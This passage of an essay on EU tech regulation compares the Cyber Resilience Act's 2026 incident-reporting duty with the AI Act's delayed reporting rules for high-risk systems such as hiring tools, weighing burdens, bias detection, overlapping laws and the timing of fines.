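Manufacturers were less ready than the authorities. The day before the reporting duty began, *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) by Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, reported that only three in ten companies were prepared. Firms had known the date since 2024, but the European Commission was still consulting on its draft guidance in April 2026 and published the final version on 27 July, less than seven weeks before the duty began.

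Legislators did not delay the reporting duty, and there appears to be no formal public proposal to do so. The December 2027 date looks more vulnerable to delay. Bitkom's *CRA* (2026), a position paper from August, supports the Act's aim but argues that its success depends on clear standards and enough capacity for testing and certification. In the same month, Roith's *CRA-Normen werden konkret* (2026) still listed the vulnerability-handling standard as a draft. On 1 December, heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarised the German government's first assessment, which found that reporting was working but that test bodies and capacity were still problems. The AI Act's high-risk rules were in a similar position before legislators postponed them.

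### Could AI systems have early reporting too?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool has no duty to report serious incidents until December 2027, and the provider of an exempt tool may never have that duty. Legislators could have started the reporting duty in August 2026 for all listed uses, including old systems, and postponed testing. The main argument for the postponement is that providers can't test against standards that aren't available yet, but they don't need those standards to report a death.

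The Cyber Resilience Act already requires the makers of some AI products to report problems, but only security failures. If attackers exploit a flaw in a hiring program that runs on employers' computers, its maker must report it, but the maker doesn't have to tell anyone that the program rejects disabled applicants. Hiring tools that employers use through a browser are mostly outside the Act, because it covers cloud services only where a product needs them to perform its functions.

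Early reporting seems to impose a modest burden. A 24-hour deadline means that someone has to be on call, even at a firm that never suffers an attack. The AI Act generally allows 15 days, or less for the most serious incidents. Providers would also need to know whether their system is high-risk, and the Commission's guidelines on that question were late.

A more serious objection is that AI failures are harder to recognise than attacks. Unlike an attack on a router, bias in a hiring tool appears only as a pattern across thousands of applications, and often only the employer has the data. Without an agreed way to measure bias, two providers of similar tools could reach opposite conclusions about whether they had anything to report. Early reporting would therefore work best for deaths, injuries and failures of essential services, and would reveal much less about discrimination.

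Firms also complain about overlapping rules. ComplexDiscovery cites lawyers at DLA Piper who warn that one event can trigger reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, the GDPR, the general cybersecurity directive and the financial sector's own rules, each with different thresholds. An early AI reporting duty would have added to the overlap. The AI Act limits the duplication by requiring providers of listed systems who already have equivalent reporting duties to report only breaches of fundamental rights. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a single entry point for reports under several of these laws.

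Makers may also hesitate to report to an agency that can later act against them. In Germany, the federal cybersecurity office is to receive the reports and supervise the market. ZVEI (2026), the association of electrical manufacturers, wants the two roles clearly separated. The IT security association TeleTrusT doubts that the office will have enough staff for all its tasks, according to Euro Security's *Germany* (2026). The Act offers makers some reassurance, since reporting does not in itself increase their liability.

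The delay in fines seems to me a bigger weakness. Several large AI developers published no training summaries during the year when nobody could fine them, and a maker has a stronger motive to hide an attack than they had to withhold a summary. An early reporting duty for AI would be much more useful if the fines started on the same day.
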